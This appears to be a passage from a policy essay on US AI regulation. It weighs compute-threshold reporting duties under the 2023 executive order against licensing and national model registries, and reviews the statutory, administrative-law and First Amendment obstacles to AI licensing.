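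On January 26, 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would notify the department by email, and officials would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a partial answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear.

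The proposal settled some questions about how to count training compute. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it counted fine-tuning as well as pre-training as training. The duty to notify covered "any AI model training run" of sufficient size, although the department said it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models. A company planning a large enough weather model would therefore have had to notify the department by email, but it could have explained in its answers to the department's questions that the model was not a dual-use foundation model.

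Officials justified the rule on national defense grounds. They wanted to know whether American companies were building models that arms manufacturers could use, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them. The department also said the rule would help the government keep pace with the technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirement for AI Model Developers*. None of these purposes required officials to decide which models were safe enough to release.

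The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all were well-resourced technology firms. Together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Although this requirement was light, Omaar (2024) objected to its use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation.

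President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had been in force for less than 15 months.

### The cost of drawing the line badly

If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. A company waiting for a license could lose far more. A cluster at the order's threshold has about 100,000 H100 chips, which cost $4.3 million a day at the 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip. If the chips stood idle for 30 days, the company would lose about $130 million. It could reduce the loss by finding other work for the chips, but its rivals would still gain a month.

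A duty is worth imposing on every developer above a threshold if

q × B > C

where q is the share of covered models that are dangerous, B is the harm the duty prevents when a model is dangerous, and C is what it costs each developer. The smallest share that justifies the duty is therefore C / B. In the following table, the costs are rough and the harms are invented. The license prevents ten times as much harm as the report.

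| | Report | License |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per covered model (C) | $50,000 | $130 million |
| Harm prevented per dangerous model (B) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Smallest share of dangerous models that justifies the duty | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 77 |

So a report is worthwhile even if nearly every covered model is harmless, while a license needs a much more accurate threshold. But the greater the harm a license could prevent, the less accurate its threshold has to be. A license that prevented an epidemic costing $1 trillion would be justified even if only about 1 in 7,700 covered models were dangerous. Someone who expects disasters on that scale can reasonably accept a crude threshold for licenses too.

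If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the government learns nothing about it under either reporting or licensing. Reporting does, however, give developers less reason to stay below the threshold. Few companies would shrink a training run to avoid 333 hours of paperwork, but they might do so to avoid waiting a month for a license.

Reports can also help officials set a better threshold for licensing. If companies disclose both the compute used to train each model and its results on tests of hacking or biology, officials can see how closely the two are related. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith suggested that the Commerce Department could use the order's reports to identify developers who might later need a license.

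However, the order was poorly designed for finding out whether 10^26 was too high. Nearly all general-purpose models were below that level and did not have to be reported, so the department would have had little evidence about danger at, say, 10^25. A government that wants to learn where a licensing threshold belongs needs a lower threshold for reports. Outside researchers would have learned even less than the department, since the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

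Collecting the information was risky because anyone who broke into the files could have learned how the leading companies protected their model weights. The department called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

People who doubt that AI can be measured well don't necessarily prefer reports to licenses. Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, yet concluded that licenses should require rigorous tests throughout training and after release. That would force companies to take testing seriously, but the government would need tests good enough to justify refusing a license, and Smith acknowledged that developing them would take a lot of research.

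### A national registry

Three months before the order, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments should first find out who was building the most advanced models. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company.

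The proposal would require developers to register models above a threshold of size and capabilities, set slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the weights or the data. It would be illegal to offer or use an unregistered model above the threshold. If GPT-4's successor had to be registered, a bank that wanted to use it could ask OpenAI for proof of registration.

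This ban would have given the registry more force than the executive order had. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration, and nobody could then lawfully use its model. Officials could therefore stop a model because its developer had lied about it, but not simply because it was dangerous. But "inadequate" is a flexible word, and an agency that kept rejecting filings until a developer ran more safety tests would be licensing models in practice.

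Hadfield and colleagues also expected the registry to expose suspicious developers, because anyone who avoided such an easy duty would deserve a closer look from the police. That reasoning works for a company that openly sells an unregistered model, but not for one that trains a model in secret and keeps it. They described registration as a foundation for licensing where the need became clear, such as for models that manage the power grid. In October 2024, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed in *AI Model Registries* that developers report qualifying models before public release.

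Cuéllar also helped write the feasibility study by Guha and colleagues, which shows that even a registry is harder to run than it sounds. In a sample of clinical trials, almost 55 percent violated federal reporting rules despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials were reluctant to punish violators. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 AI models in 2023. If a badly drawn threshold covered 1 percent of them, officials would have more than 1,200 filings to check.

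There is also evidence that registration works. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. A registry of AI models would give each one an official identity, so a regulator that received three complaints could tell whether they were about the same model.

Licensing has all the difficulties of a registry, and the agency also needs criteria for refusing a license. Regulators can design a crash test around common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of typical uses. Developers also update their models often. Under a registry, a developer can amend its entry after an update, but a licensing agency has to decide whether the updated model needs a new license. If 15 companies each updated one model every month, the agency would have to make 180 of these decisions a year.

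Guha and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration has begun to approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance, but they think its approach may not suit frontier models. They would rather have developers report harmful incidents, as drug manufacturers do, so that the government could learn about new risks before it designed heavier rules. They also question whether AI is always the right thing to regulate, and suggest that inspecting laboratories that make genetic material to order may be a more effective way to prevent biological attacks.

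### The legal tests for a license

A license would be easier to challenge in court than a reporting duty, since a developer that cannot work without a license has more reason to sue. A court would first have to decide whether Congress had authorized the license. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that existing law could not support a full licensing system. In theory, the president could have used another part of the Defense Production Act to reserve scarce chips for companies that met certain conditions. The institute calls this unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive, and no administration had used that power since the Cold War.

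Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) likewise argues, about President Trump's 2026 order, that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need new legislation before it could approve AI models.

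Licensing AI by use has an advantage because agencies such as the FDA already have authority over some uses. A general license based on compute, capabilities or data centers would need a new law. Congress could write a compute threshold into that law. If the law required licenses for "frontier models" without defining the term or clearly delegating the definition to an agency, the courts would decide what it meant, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended their deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

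Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can also strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency doesn't connect the evidence to its decision. To justify a reporting rule at 10^26 operations, the agency might only need to say that officials want to know about the largest models. To justify a license at the same threshold, it would have to explain why a developer needs permission at 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not at 9 × 10^25. Courts don't require proof that a threshold is exactly right, but in 2023 there was no evidence that danger began anywhere near 10^26.

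An agency can most easily justify a use trigger when it has records of real harm, such as wrong diagnoses. A capability trigger is also easy to justify if the capability test predicts harm, but it is hard to tell from a data center's size what happens inside. Congress can avoid having to justify a threshold this way by writing the number into the statute, because the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement applies only to agencies. Courts usually ask only whether lawmakers could have had a rational reason for a law, unless it burdens a basic right such as free speech.

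Fair notice, a part of due process, means that people must be able to find out what a law requires before the government punishes them for breaking it. Compute and data center thresholds give fair notice if the law explains what to count. A capability trigger can too if the test is public, but a classified test gives very little notice. The terms "sophisticated" models and "high-risk" uses need further definition. Unclear wording does less damage in a reporting rule than in a licensing rule, because a developer in doubt can file a report and keep working instead of having to stop and ask whether it needs a license.

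### Free speech and prior approval

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can speak or publish. Courts have not settled whether it protects AI models. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export Snuffle, his encryption program. He argued that the rule kept him from teaching or publishing his own research without permission, and a district court ruled that software could be speech. The appeals court didn't extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and the case does not bind courts elsewhere.

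Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody uses to explain an idea to another person. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. Under that assumption, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

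These safeguards are easier to provide under some triggers than others. A compute threshold makes it clear who needs a license, though the agency still needs a standard for granting one. A capability test that takes months would make prompt decisions difficult, and a developer could hardly contest a classified result in court.

If the law targets particular content, the government must usually show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so it can't cover much more or much less speech than necessary. Schuett similarly requires that a definition be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, but here a court could enforce the requirement. A test for instructions on making biological weapons might count as content-based. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive, because the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.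 They are less sure that courts would accept a more speculative danger, such as losing control of an AI system, as a justification.

Compute thresholds are safer under the First Amendment because they don't depend on what a model produces. Data center licenses are the safest, since, according to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware. A license to use AI in hiring should also raise fewer difficulties than a license to publish a model, because it would mainly regulate a business decision.

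A reporting duty can also raise free-speech questions because it forces a company to disclose something, but it doesn't make anyone wait to publish. Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be a larger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment.

### How much doubt about the trigger explains

Neither Section 4.2 of the order nor the 2024 proposal explains why the administration chose reports over licenses. Officials cited defense and the speed of progress as reasons for wanting information, but any account of why they did not require licenses is an inference.

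The best explanation is that no statute authorized a general AI license. Without one, the Biden administration could not have required such a license even if testers in 2023 could have measured danger perfectly. Its later conduct supports this explanation. In its final week, in January 2025, it used its power under export law to require a license to export to many countries the unpublished weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The officials who wrote that rule evidently did not consider 10^26 too crude a threshold for every kind of license, although an export license leaves a developer free to train and sell its model at home. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would rescind the rule.

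Doubt about what should trigger the reporting requirement affected the order's design. The secretary of commerce had to keep revising the thresholds, and the secretary of homeland security had to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These instructions are consistent with an administration that wanted to learn first and perhaps regulate later, but they don't show that it would have asked for licenses if it had been more certain.

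Officials did cite uncertainty as a reason for holding back in a related case. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Opposition from open-source developers may also have influenced that decision. But the recommendation came nine months after the executive order and can't establish what motivated the order.

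The order may have avoided licenses partly for fear of entrenching large firms. Its text gives this explanation some support, since it calls for a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" where small developers can continue to innovate. Smith warns that licensing could strengthen the dominant companies, as do Guha and colleagues. But that passage in the order doesn't mention licensing, and with a threshold of 10^26 operations, almost every license applicant would have been a large company anyway.

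A preference for voluntary commitments is a weaker explanation for why the order required reports instead of licenses. In July 2023, seven leading companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Defense Production Act could have supported further agreements, even on how fast training runs grew, by protecting the companies from antitrust suits. Instead, the administration made reporting compulsory. A preference for voluntary commitments better fits President Trump's 2026 order, which made the review of new models voluntary, at least on paper.

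Doubt about what should trigger a license may have had more influence in Congress, which could have created the missing authority to require one. Congress enacted neither the Blumenthal-Hawley framework nor a July 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required dominant online platforms, including those offering generative AI, to get licenses. Guha and colleagues predicted that disagreement over details might lead Congress to do nothing, as it had done on comprehensive privacy law for a decade. Uncertainty about where to draw the line gave legislators another point to disagree on, but the privacy bills failed without a comparable measurement problem.
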